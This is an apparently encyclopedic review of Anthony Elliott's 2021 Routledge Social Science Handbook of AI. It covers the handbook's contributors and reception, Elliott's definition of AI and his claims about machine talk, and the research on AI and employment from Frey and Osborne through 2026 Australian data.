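# Anthony Elliott and The Routledge Social Science Handbook of AI (2021)

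## The handbook, its editor and its contributors

*The Routledge Social Science Handbook of AI* (the handbook) is a collection of 21 chapters by 30 authors on artificial intelligence (AI) and society. The authors write less about how the programs work than about who uses them, for what, and how they change jobs, wars, hospitals and people's sense of themselves. Anthony Elliott, a sociologist in Adelaide, edited the book and wrote its opening chapter. The handbook is a survey volume, a common type of academic book in which specialists each summarise the research on one topic for students and for colleagues from other fields.

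Routledge published Elliott's handbook as a hardback and an e-book on 13 July 2021 and added a paperback in January 2023. The copyright year is 2022, so the book appears in reference lists as both Elliott (2021) and Elliott (2022). The earlier date matters more to a reader today because the handbook came out some sixteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The talking machines in Elliott's opening chapter are Siri, Alexa and Google's Duplex.

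### Two parts and a foreword

Part I of Elliott's handbook has nine chapters (154 pages) on ways of studying AI, and Part II has twelve (202 pages) on areas of life where people use it. Each author or team has about 17 pages on average.

| | Chapter and subject | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| **Part I** | 1. The complex systems of AI | Anthony Elliott |
| | 2. Where AI is made and used (geography) | Thomas Birtchnell |
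| | 3. Psychology and AI | J. Michael Innes, Ben W. Morrison |
| | 4. AI in the age of technoscience | Jutta Weber, Bianca Prietl |
| | 5. Jobs and joblessness after AI | Ross Boyd |
| | 6. Affects after AI (on artificial companions) | Michaela Pfadenhauer, Tobias Lehmann |
| | 7. Robots and AI in anthropology | Joffrey Becker |
| | 8. AI ethics | Vincent C. Müller |
| | 9. Designing how people and machines interact | Naoko Abe |
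| **Part II** | 10. Management and organisation | Roman Batko |
| | 11. Politics of automated mobilities | Sven Kesselring, Carolin Schönewolf |
| | 12. Smart environments | Maja de Neergaard, Malene Freudendal-Pedersen |
| | 13. Models of law and regulation | Nicolas Petit, Jerome De Cooman |
| | 14. Cyber-security | Matteo E. Bonfanti, Myriam Dunn Cavelty, Andreas Wenger |
| | 15. Lethal autonomous weapons systems | Frank Sauer |
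| | 16. Worldviews in the age of computational power | Massimo Durante |
| | 17. Care robots for older people | Eric L. Hsu |
| | 18. Big data and its analysis | Jo Bates |
| | 19. Culture industries and entertainment | Sam Han |
| | 20. Medicine and health sciences | Norina Gasteiger, Elizabeth Broadbent |
| | 21. Smart borders and migration | Louis Everuss |

The division between Part I and Part II is loose. Part I includes chapters on work and companionship, which are fields in the ordinary sense, and the Part II chapters on worldviews and big data could have gone in Part I. Routledge advertises coverage "from employment and jobs to education and new digital skills", but none of the 21 chapters is about schools or universities.

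Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at UNSW Sydney and at Data61, the data science arm of Australia's national research agency, wrote the foreword. In *The World in 2062*, Walsh (2021) argues that social scientists have work to do on AI. He writes that the AI programs of the time were narrow and broke easily in strange ways. He expected machines to need another 50 to 100 years to match people, and thought most of his colleagues agreed, but he expected narrow AI to change daily life long before then. To argue for involving other disciplines, he points to the first industrial revolution. It brought steam-driven factories, but in his view the most important changes were social ones, such as universal education, pensions, unions and labour laws. The analogy is rough (labour laws and pensions came long after the first mills, and largely because people fought for them), but it explains why an engineer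 would want sociologists involved. On autonomous weapons, for instance, Walsh thinks technologists can describe what the machines can do, but everyone should have a say in whether to let a machine choose whom to kill.

### The editor

Elliott came to AI from social theory rather than computing. According to his Adelaide University staff profile, *Anthony Elliott*, he studied political science at Melbourne and then wrote a PhD in social theory at Cambridge under Anthony Giddens, one of the best-known British sociologists. Social theory here means general accounts of how societies hold together and change, and of how people form a sense of self within them. Much of Elliott's earlier writing is about the self and often draws on psychoanalysis. His most cited book, *Mobile Lives* (2010, with John Urry), is about lives spent on the move. His recorded work on AI began in 2016 with a project on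 robotics and the future of work. From 2017 to 2019 he sat on the expert group that reviewed AI for the Australian Council of Learned Academies, at the request of a government science council.

Elliott wrote two books of his own on AI around the time of the handbook. In *The Culture of AI* (2019), he argued that the AI revolution consists of large changes already under way in everyday life, and that talk of future cyborgs and super-robots distracts from them. *Making Sense of AI* (2021) covers the origins of AI, national strategies, employment, inequality, surveillance and possible futures for general readers.

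When the handbook appeared, Elliott was Dean of External Engagement and a research professor at the University of South Australia, which has since merged with the University of Adelaide to form Adelaide University. He is now Distinguished Professor of Sociology there and runs the Jean Monnet Centre of Excellence, a research centre with European Union funding, according to the university's *Renowned sociologist awarded prestigious Fellowship* (2026).

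### Who wrote the chapters, and who did not

Most of the 30 authors worked in Australia or continental Europe, with a few in Britain and New Zealand. Sociologists are probably the largest group, but the book also has contributors from other fields. Weber, at Paderborn in Germany, studies science and technology, and Freudendal-Pedersen is a professor of urban planning at Aalborg in Denmark, according to UniSA's *Erasmus+ Jean Monnet Network*. Three security scholars at ETH Zurich wrote the cyber-security chapter. Müller is a philosopher, Petit a law professor and Broadbent a health psychologist.

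Several of these contributors already knew the editor well. Birtchnell shared the 2016 robotics project with Elliott, and Hsu, Boyd and Kesselring had all written papers with him. Freudendal-Pedersen belongs to a European research network on automated transport that Elliott helped to build. Everuss and Boyd now work at the centre he directs, Adelaide University's *Jean Monnet Centre of Excellence for Digital Transformations*, which lists them as coordinator and research fellow. Handbook editors usually start by recruiting people they know, but these ties help to explain the choice of topics. Elliott's earlier European centre in Adelaide had "Mobilities" and "Migrations" in its name, and three of the twelve chapters in Part II deal with automated travel, smart surroundings and borders, while no chapter title mentions race or gender.

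Nobody on the list seems to have worked for an AI company or in technical safety research, the branch of computer science that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The list also seems to include nobody from the United States or China, where most of the leading systems come from. Abe, a sociologist, is probably the contributor who has worked most closely with engineers. According to her profile, *Naoko Abe*, she joined a humanoid robotics team in France in 2015 and led research on robotics and society at a University of Sydney robotics institute from 2018 to 2021.

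Elliott writes that a principal aim of the book is to help cross C. P. Snow's "great divide". Snow, a British novelist and scientist, complained in 1959 that literary people and scientists no longer understood each other. In the handbook, the divide is between social scientists and technical specialists. Apart from Walsh's short foreword, only the social scientists' side contributes, which fits awkwardly with that aim. One can defend the choice because company researchers have employers to protect, and a chapter on care homes or border checks needs someone who knows the subject. The defence is weaker for the few chapters that depend on what future systems might be able to do, where someone who builds or tests such systems could have caught mistakes.

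### Sociology of AI before 2021

McLay (2020), in *Anthony Elliott. The Culture of AI*, called Elliott's 2019 book a wake-up call to sociologists. Some sociologists had been writing about AI since the 1980s. In "Why not a sociology of machines?" (1985), the British sociologist Steve Woolgar urged colleagues to study how AI researchers came to make their claims instead of taking those claims as given. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, then at Xerox's research centre in California, published *Plans and Situated Actions* in 1987. She had filmed people struggling with a photocopier that had a computerised help system. The system followed a plan of what a user should be doing and could detect little more than button presses and open lids. The users worked things out as they went along, so they kept misunderstanding the system's responses, and the system kept responding wrongly to their actions.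 In *Artificial Experts* (1990), the sociologist Harry Collins argued that knowledge belongs to communities, which a computer cannot join, and that computers appear competent largely because people quietly repair their errors.

Suchman later drew on feminist studies of science in *Agencies in technology design* (2016) to ask how people and machines come to have their capacities for action. By then attention was moving from laboratories and offices to the effects of algorithms on poor people and minorities. The handbook takes up the older line of work mainly in its fourth chapter, *AI in the age of technoscience*, where Weber and Prietl (2021) discuss early and recent critiques of AI from science and technology studies. Elliott himself asks about identity, everyday life and whole societies, and says less about what happens inside research groups, where Woolgar had wanted sociologists to look.

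### Reception

The fullest published response appears to be a short review by Matthew J. Moore, a political scientist at California Polytechnic State University, which Routledge reproduces on its page for Elliott's handbook. Moore highly recommended the book and liked its range. He thought that reading so many perspectives together brought out some themes, above all that AI changes how people think, work and see themselves while remaining invisible to most of them. He also noted the "small armies of humans" who step in when the software fails, a point close to one Collins made in 1990. His reservation was that "questions are posed and controversies noted more often than answers are offered", though he expected this of a handbook. The publisher aims the book at undergraduates, but Moore guessed that specialists would be the most interested readers. Because publishers have a reason to display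 favorable reviews, this one is not good evidence of wider opinion.

Citations suggest that the handbook had a quiet reception. By early 2026 the database Scopus had counted 6 citations of the handbook as a whole and 8 of Elliott's chapter, against 129 for *The Culture of AI*, according to his Adelaide University profile. The comparison is a little unfair because scholars usually cite single chapters of a handbook, and those citations go to the chapters' authors. Low counts also seem to be normal for handbooks, since Elliott's other edited handbooks have only slightly more citations (8 for the second edition of his *Routledge Handbook of Identity Studies* and 11 for his handbook of psychoanalysis).

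Reviewers of Elliott's own AI books made criticisms that could also apply to the handbook. McLay found *The Culture of AI* useful for students but thought it would be less so for experienced researchers, because Elliott had room for only a few thinkers on each theme and some of the choices looked arbitrary. Gubenko was harsher in *Book Review. Making Sense of AI*. She wrote that a substantial part of the book paraphrases what others have said, with Elliott moderating their debates, and regretted that it mentions education and art only briefly. Moderating is a reasonable job for a handbook's editor, more so than for a monograph's author. The handbook has no chapter on education, which is harder to excuse given its size.

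### Later collections

Three years later, Elliott (2024) edited a second handbook, *The De Gruyter Handbook of Artificial Intelligence, Identity and Technology Studies*, published on 22 July 2024 with 16 chapters by 18 authors. Seven of the 18, including Elliott, had also written for the Routledge volume. The new book is narrower, and nearly all of it concerns identity, including self-tracking, identity theft, robot co-workers and digital identities at borders. It also clearly dates from after ChatGPT's release. One chapter interprets ChatGPT through the psychoanalysis of Jacques Lacan, another follows chatbots built on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, and a third gives a history of the technological singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will one day escape human control or understanding. Unlike the Routledge volume, the new book has no chapters on law, cyber-security or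 weapons, although its publisher still advertises coverage of "military warfare". The 2024 book is the better choice for what Elliott and his contributors say about chatbots and the self, but the 2021 one remains better on regulation and war.

Simon Lindgren, a sociologist at Umeå in Sweden, edited a rival collection, the *Handbook of Critical Studies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which has 76 chapters by 127 authors on 940 pages. Lindgren argues that most research on AI is not critical enough, and he builds on the Frankfurt School, a tradition that studies society in order to free people from domination. Whole parts of his book cover the political economy of AI, discrimination, and activism, none of which has a chapter of its own in Elliott's. Some of the cases also come from less commonly studied places. In one, 2,500 people recorded 310 hours of spoken Māori in ten days, and the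 project used the recordings to build a speech recogniser with 86% accuracy to help keep the language alive. Elliott's collection is easier to get through and covers security and weapons in more depth than its size would suggest, but Lindgren's goes much further on who profits from AI and who is harmed by it.

Subjects that had one or two chapters in 2021 now have volumes of their own. The *Handbook of Artificial Intelligence at Work* covers the economy sector by sector, including agriculture. *The Cambridge Handbook on the Law, Ethics and Policy of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Smuha, is devoted to subjects that Müller, Petit and De Cooman covered in two chapters for Elliott. Becker was the only contributor on anthropology in 2021, whereas the *Handbook on Anthropology and Artificial Intelligence* has more than thirty chapters, including one on decolonial AI in Africa and one on technology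 and race in China.

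## How Elliott defines AI and why he wants social scientists to study it

The handbook opens with Elliott's chapter, "The complex systems of AI", where he defines AI and explains why people outside computing should study it. His case for studying it is much better than his definition. The weakness of the definition matters less than one might expect, because the other authors could use their own, as Müller does in the chapter on ethics.

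### The definition

Elliott starts from a 2017 British government white paper, which defined AI as technologies that can do what would otherwise take human intelligence, for instance translating, recognising speech or making sense of images. He thinks this is a fair place to begin but too narrow, because it leaves out a key condition of AI, that a system can learn from new information and adapt to it. His own definition, "as a first approximation", is any computational system that can sense its context and react intelligently to data. A few lines later he expands this to any computational system that can sense its environment, think, learn, react and cope with surprises.

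Elliott's definition comes close to equating AI with machine learning, which means building programs that find patterns in data instead of following hand-written rules. In *Two cultures of interdisciplinarity*, Blackwell (2025) mentions an AI expert system that he designed 30 years ago for handling emergencies on the London Underground, and which he believes is still in use. Expert systems of that period typically applied rules that engineers had written down. Elliott's definition leaves out such a system, so in this respect it is narrower than the government's, which covers it and which he calls narrow.

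The definition is also hard to apply to some everyday machines. An ordinary thermostat registers the temperature and switches the heating on or off, but it doesn't learn, so the definition rightly excludes it. Some thermostats, however, record when a household turns the heat up and use those records to work out a schedule. They sense, learn and react, but it is unclear whether they also "think", because Elliott does not say what thinking is.

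A spam filter takes in messages, learns from the ones that users mark as junk, and sorts the rest. It copes less well with surprises, so a spammer who misspells the telltale words may get through. Elliott remarks that people can easily dupe many machine learning algorithms. If AI must cope with surprises, much of what everyone called AI in 2021 did not qualify. The requirement is probably better read as a matter of degree, and Elliott says at one point that self-learning operates "at a high level" when machines can manage surprises.

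By contrast, a current language model (a program that produces text after training on huge amounts of it) copes well with surprise, since it usually gives sensible answers to questions nobody has asked before. It is less clear that it learns. Engineers set the model's internal numbers during training, and those numbers normally stay fixed while people use it. The model adapts to what the user types within a conversation, but it carries nothing over to the next one unless its makers add some form of memory. It is clearly still AI, so "learn" has to include learning that finished before the model was released.

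Elliott also writes that machines might count as "AI" when they reach certain degrees of "self-learning, self-awareness and sentience". Sentience usually means the capacity to feel. Nobody thinks a spam filter feels anything, and there is no agreed test for whether a language model does. Taken literally, the remark excludes Siri and Alexa, which the same chapter treats as AI. Perhaps he is using the words loosely. In his next sentence he refers to "reflexivity", a term sociologists use for the way people watch what they are doing and revise it as they learn more. A machine that checks and corrects its own output does something similar without feeling anything. That reading fits the rest of the chapter, but if it is right, "sentience" is the wrong word and students should ignore it.

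Philip Agre, who worked in MIT's AI laboratory before turning to social criticism of the field, would have objected to the verbs in Elliott's definition. As Blackwell recounts, Agre complained that AI researchers could label any piece of code "thinking" or "learning", since the label makes no difference to what the program does. *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* goes further and argues that algorithms became able to converse and write competently only once programmers gave up trying to make them intelligent. This seems too strong, because it depends on withholding the word "intelligent" from machines that now do many things for which people used to need intelligence. But it does suggest that Elliott could have dropped "think" and defined AI by what systems do.

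### The argument, and the comparison with electricity

Elliott does not number his reasons for involving social scientists. Put in order, they run roughly like this:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology.
2. It works mostly out of sight.
3. It changes work, talk and people's sense of self.
4. People do not all respond to it in the same way.
5. So knowing how the programs work is not enough to explain what AI does to a society.
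6. So technical specialists and social scientists need to cross the divide between them.

Elliott groups AI with electricity, the combustion engine, telephony and the silicon chip as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads through most of the economy and changes how many other things are done. But unlike electricity, which is the same in every socket, an AI system often carries information about people and sorts them. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* instead compares such models to markets, democracies and bureaucracies. A price or an election result summarizes what huge numbers of people know and want. The summary loses most of the detail but is still useful, and it affects what people do next.

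This is probably the better comparison for language models, and it supports Elliott's case more than it weakens it, because social scientists already study prices, offices and elections. His point about spread also still holds. In *Field Theory*, the social scientist Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office for a time under President Biden, gives the example of credit scores, which affect a person's chances of getting housing and work as well as loans (Nelson, 2026).

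Elliott also likens AI to electricity because people do not see it working. In *The Culture of AI*, he connects this to the software code and protocols that run in the background when an airport door opens or a card payment goes through. AI is more visible now that so many people type to a chatbot every day, but they still do not see which data went into the model, or why a social media feed shows them one post and not another.

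Nelson's objection is more serious. She thinks AI is opaque largely by commercial choice, since firms release systems they do not fully understand, disclose little about them and profit from the obscurity. If she is right, the comparison with electricity makes a business decision look like a fact of nature. Elliott could reply that someone has to investigate either way, and that outsiders can. Nelson, the journalist Julia Angwin and the technologist Rina Palta did so by testing how five widely used chatbots answered questions about US elections, which did not require seeing the companies' code. They found that the chatbots routinely gave inaccurate, incomplete or misleading answers.

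### Machine talk

Elliott's account of how machines talk has aged worst. "Machine talk occurs as part of pre-programmed sequences built up through machine learning", he writes. He argues that devices give an impression of immediate conversation but draw on a vast store of code, "scripted utterances" and other people's exchanges. Most chatbots, in his account, therefore have programmed replies and can adjust only slightly when a conversation takes an unexpected turn. He also borrows the writer Brian Christian's image of machine language as a "conversational puree", an echo of billions of human conversations.

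Elliott conflates a script with a puree. "Script" was a fair description of much of what voice assistants did at the time, because although learned software worked out what the user wanted, the answer often came from a template. But OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020, a year before the handbook, and language models have no stock of replies. A model takes the text so far, calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the model until it predicts its training text well.

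In August 2026 the journal *Sociologica* published a debate among sociologists about using AI to study society. Marres's introduction, *Social Physics, or the Interpretative Turn?* (2026), summarises Michael Castelle's explanation that language models calculate which words occur together and combine their training text into new responses. *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI* (Törnberg and Uitermark, 2026) contrasts language models with older computer simulations of society, in which many simple simulated people follow written rules. Researchers know exactly why a simulated person in these older simulations did something, because they wrote the rule. A language model playing the part is close to the opposite of a pre-programmed sequence, because it can respond to situations that nobody programmed and the reason for its choice is spread across billions of parameters.

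The comparison of AI to a puree has held up better than the comparison to a script. Blackwell calls language models "purely imitative" at a technical level. Törnberg and Uitermark describe an effect they call theory leakage. If a simulated situation resembles a famous social science study, the model may reproduce the published finding because it was trained on the literature. But "imitative" can mislead, since a system that blends old material can still produce sentences, programs and arguments that nobody had written before.

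Elliott did qualify his description with "to date at any rate", and he said that Google's Duplex, which makes phone calls on a user's behalf, was already putting it in question. He later made a different argument. According to Brzeziński (2023), in *Book Review*, Elliott's *Algorithmic Intimacy* argues that AI reduces communication to "probability-based solutions" and so makes it intrinsically superficial. This account of the mechanism is now roughly right, but the conclusion does not follow from it. To judge whether a program's replies are shallow, one would have to look at the conversations and at what people get from them, not just at how the program selects its words.

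Elliott supports his claim about the scale of machine talk with two numbers, but neither is much use. One is an estimate that machine-to-machine and person-to-machine communication make up more than 60% of internet traffic. Loading a web page is arguably person-to-machine communication, so the figure is weak evidence about talk. The other is a forecast, which he attributes to the advisory firm Gartner, that by the mid-2020s the average person would have more conversations with chatbots and robots than with their partner. Now that the mid-2020s have passed, a great many people use chatbots daily, as the forecast implied, but the comparison with partners is probably false for the average person. It is also very hard to judge, because it is unclear whether asking a smart speaker for the weather counts as a conversation, or how to treat people who have no partner.

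### The self, and different reactions to AI

Elliott reasons that people's jobs are tied to their identity and that AI threatens many jobs, citing some alarming estimates, so it is unsurprising that people feel troubled. He then says it is "certain" that AI has a profound impact on how people experience themselves. "Certain" is too strong, because he offers no study of anyone's sense of self at that point, and critics have made much the same claim about earlier media.

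Later work develops this idea. Brzeziński reports that Elliott's 2023 book examines apps for romance, therapy and friendship, and argues that people who rely on predictive algorithms can end up shut out of their own emotional lives. This is still mostly theory. Nelson cites a more concrete example from Marion Fourcade and Henry Farrell. People trust recommendation letters and performance reviews partly because somebody took the trouble to write them. When AI writes them, the work is faster, but readers have less reason to believe the writer is sincere.

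Elliott's remark that AI does not produce "a common set of human reactions or values" may sound obvious. People also respond differently to cars and breakfast cereal, and market researchers can study those differences. His example in *The Culture of AI* is more interesting because it shows that one person can have conflicting reactions. Elliott notes that people who protest against military drones may also want a drone to bring their books, and that drones deliver blood to clinics in Rwanda. Nelson defends the premise better, arguing that race, class and place shape how people experience AI and that averages hide this. AI-assisted surveys may miss people who leave few digital traces, or whose way of speaking differs from the training data. Finding out what AI means to them takes long fieldwork, which a software team is unlikely to do, and a quick poll is unlikely to be enough.

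### Complex systems and the limits of technical knowledge

Elliott's reason for not leaving AI's social effects to technical people alone seems to be the complex systems of the chapter's title. Routledge describes his introduction only as a survey of "convergences and divergences" between social theory and the digital revolution, but he explains the term in *The Culture of AI*. He describes technological and social systems that organise themselves, adapt and change unpredictably, with feedback that pushes them away from balance. He stresses their scale (over 3 billion people were online when he wrote) and their dependence on older technology. Wireless devices need wires and cables whose history goes back to the telegraphs of the 1830s, and high-tech offices still use paper.

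If AI and society together form such a system, people couldn't predict what will happen once millions use a program, even from a perfect description of it. Kondor, Hafez and colleagues support this from outside sociology in *Complex systems perspective in assessing risks in artificial intelligence*, arguing that AI should be studied in its social and political context because technology, inequality and collective decisions feed back on one another over long periods.

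But Elliott draws on two meanings of "complex", which Törnberg and Uitermark separate. For physicists, a system is complex when its overall behaviour comes from interactions among simple parts, as in a flock of birds. For anthropologists, social life is complex because it is full of meanings that shift as soon as someone tries to define them. Physicists can often model the first kind of complexity. In Thomas Schelling's segregation model, people with only a slight preference for neighbours of their own group end up in highly segregated districts. Törnberg and Uitermark point out that the model assumes the two groups and their preferences, which a serious study of segregation would have to explain. Elliott takes his vocabulary of feedback and non-linearity from the physicists, but his main concerns, such as identity and everyday life, are complex in the anthropologists' sense. He offers no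 model that would produce predictions, so the vocabulary works mainly as a metaphor, though it still gives a reason to look beyond the code.

Agirdag argues in *How social theory missed a Copernican moment with large language models* that social theory had relevant ideas, such as the agency of nonhuman things and communication that refers to itself, but rarely took part in designing the models. Engineers built them with little of its help, but this does not refute Elliott, because building a technology and explaining its consequences are separate tasks. His own passage on machine talk does show that social scientists can know too little about the technology, just as engineers can know too little about its social effects. A theory of how chatbots affect the self will go wrong if it assumes they rely on scripts that they do not have.

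### Snow's two cultures

Elliott says that the two sides must cross Snow's "great divide", but Snow's divide suits his argument awkwardly because it separated literary people from scientists. In *The Two Cultures*, Snow (1959) recalls that once or twice, when provoked, he asked educated company how many of them could describe the second law of thermodynamics, which he considered about equal to asking whether they had read a work of Shakespeare's. Sociologists fitted neither group, and some of Snow's American sociologist friends refused to be classed with literary people they "wouldn't be seen dead with". Snow respected the objection and warned that two is "a very dangerous number", but he kept the division into two cultures.

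The encyclopedia entry *Two Cultures* says that by 1964 Snow had acknowledged a third culture, made up of social scientists who studied the human effects of the scientific revolution. That description fits Elliott's contributors well. The entry also says Snow ultimately implied that more science and technology would solve the problems he described. Elliott, by contrast, wants technical people to see that they need help. According to the New York Academy of Sciences' *The Culture Crosser*, Snow later wished he had called the lecture "The Rich and the Poor" and suggested that many people had missed its main point.

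Blackwell, who was an AI engineer before he became an academic, thinks the important divide is between people who make things and people who criticise them, whatever their subject. This divide fits the handbook better than Snow's does, since nearly all its authors write as critics or observers. Agre's remedy was for makers to learn more philosophy and social theory, and he also thought that philosophers could contribute little to AI unless they built some. Blackwell doubts that many people can be both maker and critic in a field that moves so quickly.

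### Two positions from 2026

Nelson treats AI as a source of questions for social theory, an object of study and a research tool. For the questions, she draws on Max Weber, who wrote about how calculation and bureaucracy confine people, and W. E. B. Du Bois, who documented in 1902 how automation displaced Black craftspeople who had no political protection. She includes the minerals, power supplies and workers behind AI in the object of study. Elliott's case covers the first two roles, but he is more interested than Nelson in the self and less interested in who gains and who loses.

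Elliott's case for social scientists studying AI hardly touches on its use as a research tool. *AI and Social Theory* (Mokander and Schroeder, 2021) was already examining how far AI could help build social theory in the year the handbook appeared. AI as a research tool is also the main subject of the *Sociologica* debate. Marres reports that Castelle, Törnberg and Uitermark see a chance to bring language and meaning into computer models of society, while Carrie Friese fears that automated reading of huge text collections will replace close contact with particular people and places.

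Nelson sees "a strong case" for social scientists to refuse altogether to use proprietary models as research tools, because companies hide the training data, change models without warning and can withdraw access. She distinguishes using these models as tools from studying them. A sociologist can study a company's chatbot, as she did with the election questions, without relying on it to analyse interviews.

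In the same debate, Gane and Burrows argue in *Sociology and the Politics of AI* (2026) that sociologists used to treat AI as a set of bounded systems and ask how a machine might mimic human judgement. They think this approach no longer works because AI has become an infrastructure with a few private owners and large government customers. They point to the data company Palantir, which has a contract with Britain's National Health Service, initially worth £330 million, and a $30 million contract to build a platform for US immigration enforcement. Governments install such systems before anyone supervises them, and by the time someone does, the systems are hard to abandon.

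The criticism applies only partly to Elliott. He defines AI as a bounded system, a single machine that senses and reacts, but his account of it as "everywhere and nowhere at once" is already about infrastructure. In his opening argument, he describes AI as something that "creeps" into people's lives, but he leaves out who owns it and says little about who sells it or who signs the contract.

Gane and Burrows also overstate how new their question is. They cite the philosopher Jean-François Lyotard, who was asking about corporate power over machine knowledge in the 1980s. Much of their article traces AI's politics to *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1997 book that urges the rich to escape democratic taxation. The investor Peter Thiel, a backer of Palantir and OpenAI, admires the book. Gane and Burrows say they are documenting shared ideas, not proving that the book caused anything. The procurement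 contracts are much better evidence for their view than Thiel's admiration for the book.

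## Work, inequality and bias

Elliott and one of his contributors disagree about jobs. In the opening chapter, Elliott cites research from the US, the UK, Japan and Australia estimating that AI and automation put about 40% to 50% of existing jobs at risk within 15 to 20 years. Ross Boyd, who wrote the chapter on employment, doubts that such totals are very informative. The evidence so far favors Boyd, though his position has a weakness that could matter more as AI improves.

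### Boyd's case against the totals

Boyd (2021), in *Work, employment and unemployment after AI*, stresses the "radical uncertainty and complexity" of how any technology develops and spreads. He had set out much of the reasoning in *Employment and the workforce* (2018), a paper for the Australian Council of Learned Academies. He writes that people have argued about machines and jobs for more than 200 years, and that the debate over AI repeats that argument in many ways. One side expects AI to affect work roughly as earlier technologies did. The other expects a different outcome because the new machines can act on their own and are arriving faster than institutions can adapt. Boyd thought the evidence was too limited to settle the question, because many of the new capabilities were still experimental and only some workplaces had begun to use them.

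Job totals also leave out most of what happens to people. From 1994, Australia lost about 17,000 jobs in the traditional printing trades and gained about 30,000 graphic designers, but that net gain does not help a printer who cannot retrain. Driverless trains in the Pilbara, a remote mining region, moved work to control centres in the state capitals, a shift that would barely show in a count of jobs.

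Boyd ends with the more sociological argument that asking how many jobs machines will take assumes that machines work alone. He cites research on US Air Force drones, which depend on a great deal of human labour that the word "unmanned" conceals. He adds that stories about technology help shape it, because companies and governments plan around them. In *Technology, innovation, employment and power*, Boyd and Holton (2018) had already criticised technological determinism, the belief that technology alone decides what happens to a society.

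The handbook chapter also draws on *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), an essay by the British economist John Maynard Keynes. Keynes described technological unemployment as what happens when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He called it a "temporary phase of maladjustment" and predicted that living standards in advanced countries would rise four- to eightfold within a century. Boyd takes up the two new problems that Keynes thought would follow once people had escaped "Adam's Curse", the need to work for a living. These are probably how people would fill their free time and how they would share out the remaining work. Keynes thought most people would still want some work, and suggested a fifteen-hour week. Living standards in rich countries have risen roughly as he expected, but full-time workers still work far more than fifteen hours,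 which helps Boyd's case because it shows that a good forecast of output can be a poor guide to working hours.

The term "radical uncertainty" is weak because it fits almost any outcome. A minister who must decide this year how much to spend on retraining needs at least a rough range. Boyd's 2018 paper gives one from later studies, which put the share of jobs at risk at 6% to 12% across 21 mostly rich countries, and at about 9% in Australia. Elliott leaves these lower figures out of his summary, although he sat on the expert group for which Boyd wrote the paper. If AI ever pushed unemployment to 20%, people would need to know the total before anything else.

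Spencer (2026), in *Rethinking the economics of AI*, extends the criticism of job totals by arguing that a job can survive and still get worse, for instance when employers use AI to watch their staff more closely. Spencer also thinks that economists who now praise work for giving life meaning have dropped an older hope that technology would let people work less.

### Where "nearly half of all jobs" came from

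The figure comes from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). They drew 702 occupations from a US government database that describes the tasks and skills of each. With a group of machine learning researchers, they picked 70 they felt confident about and asked whether the best computer-controlled equipment could do all the tasks in each, given enough data. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, count 37 for which the answer was yes.

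Frey and Osborne then trained a program to reproduce these answers from nine characteristics of each job. They chose characteristics that they expected to make a job hard to automate, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. The program gave each of the 702 occupations a probability of automation. They called an occupation high-risk if its probability was above 0.7. High-risk occupations made up 47% of US employment in 2010, or about 65 million jobs.

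They tested the program by training it on half of the 70 labels and checking it against the other half. It scored 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the program could imitate the researchers' opinions, but not that the opinions were right. Coelli and Borland doubt some of them. The researchers judged accountants and auditors fully automatable, for example, although the job includes interviewing staff and interpreting a firm's results. They also assumed that the data would be there, when collecting information is a large part of many skilled jobs. (Coelli and Borland's own view that interpretation lies outside what AI can do has aged badly.)

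Coelli and Borland also list studies that applied the same American probabilities to other countries, including the UK, Japan and Australia. Elliott names those three alongside the US, so his evidence from four countries probably comes mostly from a single set of judgements.

Frey and Osborne used "at risk" to mean that machines could do a job, not that the job would be lost. They wrote that they made no attempt to forecast how the mix of occupations would change. But they also wrote that high-probability occupations were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon", so readers who took the number as a forecast had some reason to.

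Automating most of the tasks in a job can either reduce or increase the number of people employed to do it. Suppose an insurer employs 100 claims handlers whose job consists of ten tasks, each taking a tenth of their time, and software can now do six of them. Each claim then needs 40% of the labour it used to. If the number of claims stays the same, the insurer needs only 40 handlers, and 60 lose their jobs. If it cuts its prices and attracts enough customers to raise claims to two and a half times the old number, it needs all 100 again. If claims triple, it needs 120. Demand for insurance probably would not grow that much, because people need only one policy per car, but demand for software or translation might.

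The software may also create work. If checking its output takes as long as two of the old tasks, each claim needs 60% of the old labour, and 60 handlers keep their jobs even without growth.

Under the rule Frey and Osborne used to label 70 occupations, these claims handlers would have counted as safe, because four tasks remain. But the program alone scored most occupations, and if it had given claims handling a score above 0.7, all 100 people would have counted as at risk.

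The effect of automation on a job also depends on which tasks the software takes over. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks, for whom similar automation had opposing effects on employment and pay. If software takes over the easy tasks, the remaining work demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify and pay can rise. Pay can fall if it takes over the hard tasks, because newcomers can do what is left.

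### Employment by 2026

Handel (2026), in *Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment*, checked predictions of mass job loss and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections of modest change against employment data for 2010 to 2023. The data strongly favoured the Bureau's projections. Handel found little evidence of mass displacement or of any technology-driven break with earlier trends. This refutes the popular reading of Frey and Osborne more than their stated claim, since they said they were not forecasting employment. Coelli and Borland had tried a fairer test, asking only whether occupations with higher Frey and Osborne scores did worse between 2013 and 2018. They found that the scores added nothing to the older division of jobs into routine and non-routine.

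Handel's data stop about a year after ChatGPT's release. The most careful study here of the period since then is *AI and employment in Australia* (2026), by the Australian government's employment department (DEWR). DEWR followed 355 occupations every quarter from February 2015 to February 2026 and ranked them by how far generative AI could automate them. After November 2022, employment grew by 5.6% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 9.5% in the least exposed fifth. DEWR then compared each occupation with its own earlier trend and found that employment was about 2% below trend in occupations one standard deviation more exposed than average.

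The 2% figure loses statistical significance when DEWR uses either of two other measures of exposure, or leaves the COVID period out of the earlier trend. Many of the exposed jobs, such as filing clerks and keyboard operators, were in decline long before ChatGPT. DEWR also had no data on which firms had adopted AI. Still, the effect is clearer in recent quarters than just after ChatGPT's release, as one would expect if firms take time to reorganise.

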